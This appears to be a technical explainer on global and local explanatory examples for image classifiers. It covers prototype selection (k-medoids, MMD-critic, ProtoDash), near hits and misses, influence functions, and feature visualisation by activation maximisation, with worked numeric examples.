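# Global and local explanatory examples for image classifiers: how they are made and whether they help people

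## What explanatory examples are, and how global and local ones differ

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "koala" or "ski resort". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, often number in the many millions and are set by training on labelled pictures. Nobody can tell why a picture got its label by reading the weights, so researchers have developed methods for explaining trained classifiers, some of which show pictures. To explain why a photograph was labelled "ski resort", such a method might show a typical ski resort from the training images, a very similar photograph with a different label, or a copy of the photograph altered so that the classifier no longer labels it "ski resort". Pictures used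 in this way are called explanatory examples.

The appeal of explanatory examples is partly psychological. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain with real data, points out that people use examples to explain things to one another in everyday life. The better-known alternative is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. Researchers have questioned whether such maps reflect what happens inside a network, and the same doubt applies to examples.

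### From picture to label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network whose 50-layer version is called ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is old but a convenient example, because its path from picture to label is short to describe and many later classifiers end in much the same way. The input is a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture and turn it into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the 49 positions gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, called the embedding, which represents the whole image just before the network assigns a label.

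The last layer turns the embedding $v$ into a score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which He and colleagues trained the network:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot v + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is a list of 2,048 weights belonging to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest score.

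It follows that pictures with the same embedding get the same scores, however different their pixels, so we learn more about the classifier from the distance between embeddings than from the distance between pixels. The decision boundary between two classes $a$ and $b$, where the network is undecided between them, is the set of embeddings for which $z_a = z_b$. This boundary is flat in the space of embeddings but can be extremely convoluted in the space of pixels, which is one reason people want examples of what lies on either side.

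### Units, sparse autoencoders and image generators

Some explanations describe part of the network rather than its final label. One such part is a unit, which is a single neuron, channel or direction. Its activation is a number that a researcher can read off for any image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older network, after training it to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training set had no "airplane" class, yet unit 150 activated strongly on airplanes. A threshold on that unit's activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing scores 50%).

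Many units respond to more than one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) shows a neuron in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. It converts an embedding into a list of numbers, up to 64 times as long in the paper's experiments, and allows only a few entries (at most 20 in the paper's setting) to differ from zero. It is trained to rebuild the original embedding from those few entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the embedding, which researchers can treat as a new unit. They hope each direction will represent one concept, but the training objective does not guarantee this. For example, an autoencoder may split "striped belly" in bird photographs into one direction for stripes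 and another for bellies (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*).

New pictures can be made with a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. A generative adversarial network has two parts that are trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image and learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. After training, only the generator is used, and gradual changes to its input numbers produce gradual changes in the picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. It creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps, or edits a photograph by starting from a partly noised version of it. Either model can act as a generative prior, a model of natural images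 that keeps a synthetic example looking like a photograph.

### Scope and origin

Most explanatory examples can be sorted by scope and origin. A local example explains the classifier's decision on one input, while a global example illustrates how the classifier behaves in general. Examples are either selected from real images, usually the training set, or generated.

| | Selected from real images | Generated |
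|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Class prototypes; real images that most excite a unit | Preferred inputs |
| **Local** | Near hits and near misses | Counterfactual images |

A class prototype is a real image, or part of one, that represents a class. A preferred input is a synthetic image optimised to maximise a class score or a unit's activation. Near hits are the real images closest to the input that share its label, and near misses are the closest ones with a different label. A counterfactual image is the input changed as little as possible to make the classifier return a different label. *Explaining Image Classifications with Near Misses, Near Hits and Prototypes* (Herchenbach, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines prototypes with near hits and near misses for domain experts, with industrial metal castings as its main case.

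Near misses and counterfactual images are more closely related than the table suggests. For an input $x$ and a classifier $h$, Poché and colleagues describe both as the image $x'$ closest to $x$ for which $h(x') \neq h(x)$. The result is a near miss if the search covers only the training images. A search over all possible images gives either a counterfactual image or an adversarial example, in which the change is too faint for a person to notice but still alters the label.

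Choosing between real and generated examples therefore means trading closeness to the input against realism. A real photograph is plausible by definition, but the nearest one with another label may differ from the input in pose, background and lighting, especially where training images are sparse. A generated image can stay very near the input but may look like nothing a camera would produce. A generative prior can fix this, but the explanation of one model then depends on another. Poché and colleagues prefer real images for these reasons. However, the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that showing real records as explanations can breach the privacy of the people in them, which matters if the training images are medical scans.

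The cells of the table are not watertight either. *ProDG* (2026), for instance, concerns generated prototypes for settings without access to data.

### What "global" can mean

The word "global" covers at least three different claims, and authors do not always say which one they mean. The first is that an example is typical of a class, as a photograph of a snowy slope with a lift may be for the ski-resort class. The second is that a set of photographs is typical of what one unit responds to, and these could all show snow even if none shows a resort. The third is that the classifier has a tendency across all inputs, for example that it usually stops predicting "ski resort" when the snow disappears.

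Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell when they removed each one by forcing its output to zero. The four units whose removal did the most damage detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four together cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The images that excite a unit suggested the word "snow", but only the removals, measured over many photographs, showed that the network's ski-resort answers depended on that unit.

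Combining many local explanations can also reveal a classifier's tendency. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) finds local explanations for each image, maps them to named object parts, and then searches for a short list of explanations that covers the classifier's predictions on the entire dataset. Because the resulting global explanation summarizes individual cases, it can include a count of the cases it covers, which a single typical picture lacks.

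### One prototype, two uses

Whether an example is global or local depends as much on how it is used as on the image itself. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) give prototypes two roles. A small set of them summarises the classifier, and the one nearest to a given input helps to explain that input's label. They work with tabular data, but *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation methods for satellite and aerial imagery, makes the same distinction for image models. Karolczak's slide presentation *Explainable AI* puts the local explanation in a simple form: the input belongs to this class because it is more similar to this prototype than to that one.

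How much "closer to this than to that" explains depends on whether the classifier compares distances. Part-prototype networks do so when they compute their scores, but ResNet-50 computes weighted sums instead. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are the embeddings of a ski-resort prototype and a mountain prototype. A rule that picks the nearer prototype has a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line from $p$ to $q$. ResNet-50's boundary is also flat, but its direction depends on $w_a - w_b$, the difference between the two classes' weights, and its position also depends on the constants. The two boundaries need not coincide, and for inputs that fall between them, the nearer-prototype rule gives a different label from the classifier.

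To measure the mismatch, one runs the nearest-prototype rule on many images and counts how often it agrees with the classifier. Karolczak and Stefanowski call this figure fidelity. They say that a limited number of prototypes can approximate a model's decision boundaries, which is reasonable for a whole set with high fidelity but not for one picture of a slope shown on its own.

### What each kind can and cannot answer

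A class prototype shows what an ordinary member of a class looks like. It does not show how far an image can depart from the ordinary before the label changes, because a typical image is usually far from the class boundary. A viewer who sees three snowy slopes with ski lifts also cannot tell whether the label depends on the snow, the slope or the lift.

Preferred inputs and a unit's most exciting real images show what drives a score or an activation to its extreme. They reveal little about moderate activations, which may have other causes, and they don't directly show the unit's effect on the label. For this reason, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) treats explanations drawn from such top images as correlational. It instead proposes feeding the image encoder a blank white picture, artificially activating one direction, and having a language model describe what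 the picture now appears to contain.

Near hits show which known cases the input resembles. This can make a mistake intelligible, as when a mislabelled photograph turns out to lie among training images of the wrong class. But a near hit doesn't show in what respect the images are alike. A near miss adds a real case from the other side of the boundary. Together, the two suggest that the boundary runs somewhere between them, though Poché and colleagues note that a line between two such images may cross it several times.

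A counterfactual image gives the most specific local answer, showing that a particular change was enough to alter the label of one image. Other changes might have been enough too. One altered image also does not show how often the same change matters. If erasing the lift from one photograph changes its label from "ski resort" to "mountain", the lift may be decisive in nearly every photograph of the class or in hardly any others. Finding out requires making the same edit to many images and reporting the flip rate, which is the share whose predicted label changes.

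### Three tests for an example

Anyone who makes an explanatory example has to show that it reflects the classifier and not only the data, that people can understand it, and that it improves their performance on a stated task.

Many methods fail the requirement that an explanatory example reflect the classifier. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a survey, says that most example-based explanations are not directly related to the model, and Poché and colleagues likewise find that prototypes are mostly chosen without it. If a program picks prototypes by grouping raw pixels, it returns the same pictures for ResNet-50 and for a network with random weights. Those pictures describe the dataset and by themselves explain nothing about the classifier, though one can still run the classifier on them and look for errors. Swapping in an untrained network is a good general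 check. Klotz and colleagues applied a version of it to measures of how interpretable sparse autoencoders are, and of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

An example can reflect the classifier accurately and still be unreadable to a person. An adversarial example really does change the label, but a person learns nothing from looking at it. More ordinary examples can also mislead, because a person may think two images match in colour when the network is matching their shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by stating which visual properties the match depended on. Marking the relevant regions may also help. In the user study reported in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*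 (2023), similar training images helped people judge more accurately whether an ambiguous classification was correct, but only when parts of the images were highlighted.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a related standard, that explanations of vision models must be interpretable by humans, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to permit intervention in the model. This standard is demanding about how explanations relate to the network, but it does not require that they help people do anything better. It is also not enough for people to like an explanation. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but a convincing example does harm when it appears beside a wrong label.

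Testing whether an explanation helps people therefore requires choosing a task first. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) asked participants to predict which label a high-performing image classifier would give an image. Their answers can be marked right or wrong regardless of how they feel about the explanation. Other tasks are to judge whether a given decision is correct, or to discover a bias that the experimenters know about. Success at one task is weak evidence about the others, because a picture that helps someone predict the classifier's next label may not help them notice when that label is wrong.

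## Selecting real images: prototypes, near hits and near misses

Explaining a classifier with real photographs requires choosing which images to search, which embedding to compare them in, which labels to sort them by, which rule to select them with, and how many to show. Researchers mostly try to improve the selection rule, although the embedding and labels largely determine whether the selected images reflect the classifier at all.

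### The pool, the embedding and the labels

Examples are usually selected from the training set, since the classifier learned from those images. A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere may learn more from examples selected from its own scans, because prototypes from one collection can be a poor guide to another. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists this limitation, along with the method's heavy dependence on the distance measure.

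Distances between raw pixels change with lighting and position, so two photographs of the same object can be far apart. Distances from a general-purpose network such as VGG-16 follow visible content better, but they are the same whatever classifier is being explained. Of the three options, only distances in the classifier's own internal representation depend on the classifier, so Karolczak recommends using those.

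Even within one embedding space, there are several ways to measure distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two embeddings, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. The embeddings (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore have a cosine distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of 12.7.

Prototypes can be chosen using either the true labels or the classifier's predictions. Those chosen from photographs that people labelled "ski resort" illustrate the category as it exists in the data, while those chosen from photographs that the classifier labels "ski resort" illustrate the classifier's version of the category, including its mistakes. If the classifier wrongly puts bare snowy mountains into the class, only prototypes chosen using its predictions can reveal this.

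Near misses raise a similar problem. The classifier may misclassify the nearest image with a different true label, giving it the same label as the input. There may then be no decision boundary between the two images. A near miss meant to provide information about the boundary should therefore be chosen using the predicted labels of both images.

### k-medoids and maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest rule for finding prototypes is k-medoids, a clustering method whose cluster centres must be real images. The goal is to choose the $m$ images that minimise the sum of the distances from each image in the pool to its nearest chosen image. A typical program starts with a provisional set, repeatedly tries swapping a chosen image for an unchosen one, keeps the swap if it lowers the total, and stops when no swap does.

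Suppose a pool contains five images whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. With one prototype, k-medoids chooses the image at 2, because the distances to it add up to 20, while those to the image at 1 add up to 21. With two prototypes, it can choose the images at 1 and 10, and the distances from each image to its nearest prototype then add up to 3.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed a different rule called MMD-critic. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice equals 1 when the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of images by their average similarities. Take a pool $X$ of $n$ images and a selection $S$ of $m$ images. Let $\bar{k}(X,S)$ be the average similarity over all $nm$ pairs of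 a pool image and a selected image. Let $\bar{k}(X,X)$ and $\bar{k}(S,S)$ be the averages over all pairs within each set, including the pairs of an image with itself. The square of the discrepancy is then

$$\text{MMD}^2(X,S) = \bar{k}(X,X) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,S) + \bar{k}(S,S)$$

The first term stays the same whatever one selects. Making the discrepancy small therefore amounts to making the following quantity large:

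$$J(S) = 2\,\bar{k}(X,S) - \bar{k}(S,S)$$

The first part of $J$ raises its value when prototypes resemble many images in the pool, and the second part lowers it when prototypes resemble one another. Trying every possible selection would take too long, so the program selects greedily, starting with no prototypes and repeatedly adding the image that gives the highest $J$.

For the five images above and the kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-|x-y|}$, the main candidates come out as follows.

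| Selection | Resemblance to the pool | Penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.694 | 1.000 | −0.306 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 1.000 | −0.453 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.648 | 0.684 | −0.036 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.121 |

The first pick is 1, the middle of the larger group. Adding 0 next would match the pool better than adding 10, but 0 is so similar to 1 that the penalty outweighs the benefit. The second pick is therefore 10, so each group gets a prototype. Selecting 1 twice would leave $J$ at −0.306, so an exact copy adds no benefit.

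The two methods choose different first prototypes because this kernel treats all distant images as almost equally dissimilar. The pair at 10 and 11 pulls the single medoid towards it but has hardly any effect on the first MMD pick. A wider kernel, such as $e^{-\gamma|x-y|}$ with a small $\gamma$, would give distant images more influence. The user has to choose $\gamma$, and a different value can produce different prototypes from the same images.

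The greedy procedure also has a mathematical guarantee, but only under strict conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides that reproduce parts of the paper, gives conditions under which greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible $J$. One condition is that the similarity between any two different images is at most about $1/n^3$ of an image's similarity to itself, where $n$ is the number of images in the class. For a class of 1,000 photographs that is roughly one in a billion, so a kernel that meets the condition treats practically all photographs as unrelated.

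The rule does reasonably well in practice. Kim and colleagues selected prototypes from USPS, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each test digit the label of its nearest prototype. According to Jitkrittum's slides, MMD selection made about as many errors as k-medoids or fewer, and its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes. This test measures how well the prototypes summarise the digits and gives no information about any other classifier that someone might want to explain.

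Researchers have also replaced MMD with other ways of comparing sets. *SPOT*, for example, uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto another. It likewise selects prototypes greedily and gives each one a weight.

### Criticisms

Typical images leave out the unusual members of a class, and a viewer may conclude that every member looks like the prototypes. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second set of pictures, called criticisms, which show what the prototypes fail to capture. The program scores each remaining image $x$ by the size of

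$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in X} k(x,x') - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s \in S} k(x,s)$$

An image's score is its average similarity to the pool minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large score, positive or negative, means that the prototypes misrepresent how common such images are. An additional term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

If we add a sixth image at 20 to the earlier example, the rule still picks 1 and 10 as its first two prototypes. The image at 20 then becomes the first criticism because it scores 0.167, while no other remaining image scores above 0.067.

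Kim and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of dog breeds, using an embedding of 2,048 numbers from a residual network. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These photographs are unusual, but the classifier may still label all of them correctly. One has to run the classifier on them to find out.

Participants in a pilot study then assigned a new photograph to one of six groups within a species, such as red fox or kit fox. In the pages that Jitkrittum reproduces, accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen photographs and 56% with the full collection of images. Participants took 1.04 minutes per question with prototypes alone and 1.37 minutes with criticisms added.

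Only four people took part, and each answered 18 scored questions, so the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. The task was also about categories of animals, not the output of a trained classifier. The result suggests that a few well-chosen pictures can teach a category better than a few random ones, but it doesn't show that they explain a model.

### Weighted prototypes with ProtoDash

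MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, even if one stands for thousands of images and another for a handful. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, gave each prototype $s$ a weight $w_s$ that cannot be negative. Their method scores every candidate $j$ by

$$g_j = \mu_j - \sum_{s \in S} k(j,s)\,w_s$$

where $\mu_j$ is the candidate's average similarity to the pool. The program adds the candidate with the highest score and then recalculates all the weights to fit the pool as closely as possible.

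On the original five images, ProtoDash again picks 1 first, with a score of 0.347 that also becomes its weight. Picking 1 lowers the score of its neighbour 0 from 0.301 to 0.173, but the score of 10 stays at 0.274, so 10 comes next. The final weights are 0.347 for 1 and 0.274 for 10, which reflects the larger group around 1. A slower version called ProtoGreedy recalculates the weights for each candidate before choosing. On the retail data in the paper, ProtoDash was over three times faster than ProtoGreedy and almost as accurate.

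ProtoDash can also select images from one collection to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, by choosing 200 prototypes from 1,500 images and using them to label separate test sets. When all ten digits were about equally common in the test set, ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids. As a single digit came to dominate the test set, ProtoDash did much better, because it shifted almost all its picks to that digit, while k-medoids and MMD-critic kept choosing the same mixture of digits. A similar procedure could find the training images that best represent the images a deployed classifier receives.

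### How many to show

The discrepancy can help analysts choose the number of prototypes. They plot MMD² against the number of prototypes and look for the point where the curve flattens. In the five-image example, MMD² falls from 0.605 with one prototype to 0.178 with two and 0.100 with three. Most of the drop comes from the second prototype, as expected with two groups of images.

However, this point depends on what the prototypes are for. In the MNIST experiment, Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose 200 because further prototypes improved their objective only slightly, but nobody could take in 200 pictures as an explanation. The weights make it possible to select many prototypes and show a person only those with the highest weights.

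### Ranking images by activation

To illustrate a unit, researchers usually run every image in the pool through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and show the images with the highest values. In a convolutional layer, the unit has a separate activation at each position in the image, so they must first reduce these to a single number. Taking the maximum favours images with one strong patch, while the average favours images where the pattern covers a large area. The position of the maximum also shows where to crop.

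The nine images that activate a unit most strongly are only the top 0.0007% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. If a unit responds most strongly to snow but moderately to white walls and paper, the top nine might show only snow. Sampling images at several levels of activation, including near zero, gives a fairer impression of what the unit responds to. Other researchers have tested whether people can predict a unit's responses from such pictures.

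In ResNet-50's embedding, the number at position $i$ contributes $w_{c,i} v_i$ to the score of class $c$, so even a very high $v_i$ has almost no effect on that score if the weight $w_{c,i}$ is close to zero. One can rank images by this contribution instead of by activation. Some methods estimate the contribution for earlier layers, where it is called relevance. Lapuschkin (2024) argued in a talk that relevance filters out activations that do not matter for the task, which gives cleaner clusters from which to choose prototypes. He also proposed checking whether prototypes are stable, meaning that a different random subset of the data would produce similar ones.

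### Near hits and near misses

Local examples are simpler to find. The program computes the input's embedding, measures its distance to every image in the pool, and picks the near hits and near misses from the closest images. Some software shortens the search by selecting global prototypes first. A library documented by the research project DEEL, for instance, explains an input by showing the prototypes closest to it. However, the closest prototype may resemble the input much less than the closest image in the whole pool does.

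*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* also searches for matching parts. It retrieves the 50 training images nearest to the input in the classifier's embedding, then searches them for the region most similar to the input's most important region. It ignores regions that mattered little to the classification of those images. In one example, a classifier mistook a zebra for a fence, and the matching regions showed blue background and grassy fields. This suggests that the classifier associated such scenery with fences. Confirming this would require changing the background and checking whether the label changed.

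The nearest neighbours of a misclassified image can also help to diagnose the mistake. *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models* feeds these neighbours back into the model and analyses its predictions for them, both individually and together. If the classifier gets most of them wrong too, it has a problem with that kind of image. If it gets them right, the cause is more likely something peculiar to the misclassified image. Finzel, Knoblach and Thaler (2024), in *Near Hit and Near Miss Example Explanations for Model Revision*, use the same kinds of example to revise two-class image classifiers.

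### Similar images and influential images

A near hit shows that the trained network represents two images similarly, and it would show this even if the second image had never been in the training set. It is therefore not evidence that the classifier gave an input its label because it was trained on the near hits.

Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how the classifier's error on an input would change if one training image had been absent. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the input, a list of numbers stating how its error would change if each of the network's weights increased slightly. Let $g_i$ be the corresponding list for training image $i$, and $H$ a matrix describing the curvature of the average training error. With $n$ training images, removing image $i$ changes the error on the input by approximately

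$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

A positive value means the error would rise, so the training image helped the classifier with this input. A negative value means the image increased the error.

The training images most similar to an input are not always the ones that most influence its score. If the training set contains 100 almost identical photographs of a ski slope, each may be an excellent near hit, yet removing any one of them would change very little. A mislabeled photograph may look nothing like the input and still affect its score considerably. Near hits are therefore better for showing which images the classifier treats as alike, and influential images are better for finding training data to correct or remove. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes influence functions as another way to build prototypes, which blurs this difference.

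Influence estimates are also much harder to obtain. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the full matrix $H$ would have over 600 trillion entries, and programs have to approximate it. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, but training a deep network does not guarantee this. The reliable check is to retrain the network without the image, which takes a lot of computation.

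Measures that take less computation fall in between. Grad-Cos leaves out $H$ and compares only the directions of the two gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used it to measure how close altered images were to class prototypes found with MMD-critic. The study on feature highlighting instead blanked out the matching regions in the training images and trained the network further, to see which regions its test performance depended on. Unlike the distance between two regions, that experiment can support a claim about what the network learned from.

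### A test on metal castings

Herchenbach and colleagues compared several of these choices on a realistic task. Their main data set consists of 1,100 greyscale photographs of cast metal parts, 419 labelled "ok" and 681 labelled "defective". For comparison, they used the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network for each task, reaching accuracies of 96.82% on the castings and 99.72% on the digits. They tried three embeddings: raw pixels, VGG-16 and the classifier's own.

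To choose the number of prototypes, Herchenbach and colleagues plotted MMD² and a clustering error against the number selected. Both curves flattened at about three for every embedding and both data sets. This suggests that three prototypes were enough to summarise these images, which fall into only two classes in each data set. They acknowledge that the best number varies between data sets and that surveying users would be the natural way to find it.

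They then gave each image the label of its nearest prototype and counted the correct answers. The classifier's own embedding did best throughout, partly because training had already arranged it to separate the two classes. VGG-16 beat raw pixels on the castings but not on the digits, whose plain backgrounds make pixels easier to compare. MMD selection mostly did better than k-medoids, but by a surprisingly small margin.

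The pictures themselves are more persuasive. With the classifier's own embedding, the three prototypes for "defective" showed a blowhole, abrasions and a scratch, which are the three main kinds of defect in the data. The prototypes found with VGG-16 were noticeably less varied. The classifier's embedding apparently distinguished the kinds of defect even though it was trained without separate labels for them.

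For near hits and near misses, the researchers inspected random samples by eye. Given a handwritten 7, the classifier's own embedding returned 1s with something like a corner at the top, which is what makes a 1 resemble a 7. VGG-16 soon returned plain lines. On the castings this advantage was much smaller, perhaps because the photographs were so uniform that the defects stood out in either embedding. Euclidean, Manhattan and cosine distance gave identical results in only about 30% of cases, but none was clearly better. (Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the individual numbers.)

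Herchenbach and colleagues did not run a user study, but they planned one on visual quality control. It would compare how well people could predict the network's decisions using highlighting, prototypes, or near hits and near misses. Their results are good evidence for using the classifier's own embedding, but they do not show that the pictures would help an inspector work better.

### Where selection goes wrong

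People can easily mistake a summary of the data for an explanation of the model. Kim and colleagues' slides introduce MMD-critic as a way for someone who has just received a billion images to find out what the data are like, and it suits that purpose well. But the 2021 survey mentioned above applies it to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, notes that many criticisms of the airplane class have white backgrounds, and concludes that the sky "is important for the plane". The pictures support only the conclusion that most airplanes in CIFAR appear against the sky, so they don't show whether a classifier relies on the sky or ignores it.

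Using the classifier's embedding and predicted labels reduces this problem, and testing the selected images on the classifier reduces it further. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), Herdt and Otero Baguer chose image crops to explain why a network predicts a class such as "basketball". As a test, they combined four crops into one image, using only crops for which the network did not predict the class. A ResNet-50 predicted the class for the combined image in 91.1% of cases. This result shows that the crops contain things that raise the class score, although an unnatural collage can't show how the network treats ordinary photographs.

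*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in a scoring system for prototypes, designed mainly for time series. One score measures how accurately the prototypes reflect the model's predictions, and another measures how well they represent the data set. The system averages its scores into a total, so users have to check the individual scores to notice when prototypes represent the data well but the model badly.

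Duplicates are another problem. The casting data sometimes contain several photographs of the same part from different angles, and the nearest hit for one may be another. Such a match is correct, but an inspector learns nothing about other parts from it. Ranking by activation is especially prone to selecting duplicates, because near-identical images have similar activations and the method doesn't penalise repetition. MMD selection does penalise repeated picks, but many copies in the pool still make their region look more typical than it is. The remedy is to remove near-duplicates first, or to allow only one image per object or patient.

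Different inputs can also have the same near miss. In the five-image example, suppose 0, 1 and 2 belong to one class and 10 and 11 to another. The near miss is 10 for every image in the first class and 2 for both images in the second. Herchenbach and colleagues found that near misses often stayed the same whatever the input when they used the classifier's own embedding. They explain that the search tends to return whichever images most resemble the opposite class. This becomes more likely the better a classifier separates its classes, so the embedding that is best for finding prototypes can give the least specific near misses.

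A near miss that recurs across many inputs still shows where one class comes closest to another, but it is a global example and not an explanation of any particular input. One can check for this by counting the different near misses over, say, 100 inputs. If there are only two or three, one might as well show them once for the whole class.

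## Synthesising images that a class or unit responds to most strongly

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, creates a preferred input from scratch by changing an image's pixels to raise the activation of a class or unit. Unlike a search through a pool of real photographs, it isn't limited to what the pool contains. If every snowy photograph in the pool also has a blue sky, the photographs that most activate a snow unit will all show sky, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the snow or the sky.

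### The objective and the loop

Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit, or the score of the chosen class, for an image $x$. The program looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

The penalty $R(x)$ is large for images that nobody would want, such as very noisy ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to the class scores of convolutional networks in 2013. The basic loop has changed little since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe a version that runs as follows:

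1. Start from random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which states for each pixel value how much the activation would change if that value increased slightly.
4. Change all the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds (1,000 in their experiments).

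Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

A unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) illustrates how gradient ascent works. Its activation, $3x_1 + 4x_2$, can grow without limit, so this example limits the input to length 1. The best input is then (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights and gives an activation of 5. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step, again with rescaling, raises the activation to 4.56. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ from the activation, with $R(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, gives the same optimum without the length limit.

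This optimum shows the direction the unit responds to most strongly, but it may not resemble a typical input. If all real inputs lie close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), none of them is close to (0.6, 0.8), and the unit's response to them depends almost entirely on the first number.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

An image for ResNet-50 has about 150,000 numbers instead of two. Suppose a unit gives each of them a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation is nearly invisible, but together the changes raise it by about 15. A program that follows the gradient can therefore reach a high activation by adding faint speckle, long before it produces anything recognisable. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the gradient often favours fine detail, whereas natural images consist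 mainly of coarse structure.

Early remedies penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at every step. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these methods also suppress real detail such as edges.

Another method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each gradient step, so that over many steps the program raises the average activation across all these versions. This discourages speckle that raises the activation only when each pixel is exactly in place, and favours shapes such as a wheel, which are still recognisable when the image moves by a few pixels.

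In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined such transformations with a Fourier parameterisation. Any image can be written as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and their program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. It also amplifies the coarse waves, so each step changes broad shapes more than fine detail. The program can still produce any image, but it tends to produce smoother ones.

This worked well on the networks of the time. Fel and colleagues later applied it to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as patches. They averaged the wave strengths of ten synthesised images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more fine detail than in photographs. They did not see this excess in images from older networks such as VGG.

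### Fixing the strength of the waves

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so MACO can still produce recognisable objects, but fine detail can't be stronger than its average in photographs. The fixed magnitudes replace the penalty $R(x)$. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, whereas Olah and colleagues used about a dozen. It also averages the gradients over the run to find which parts of the picture the optimisation worked on, and makes the rest transparent.

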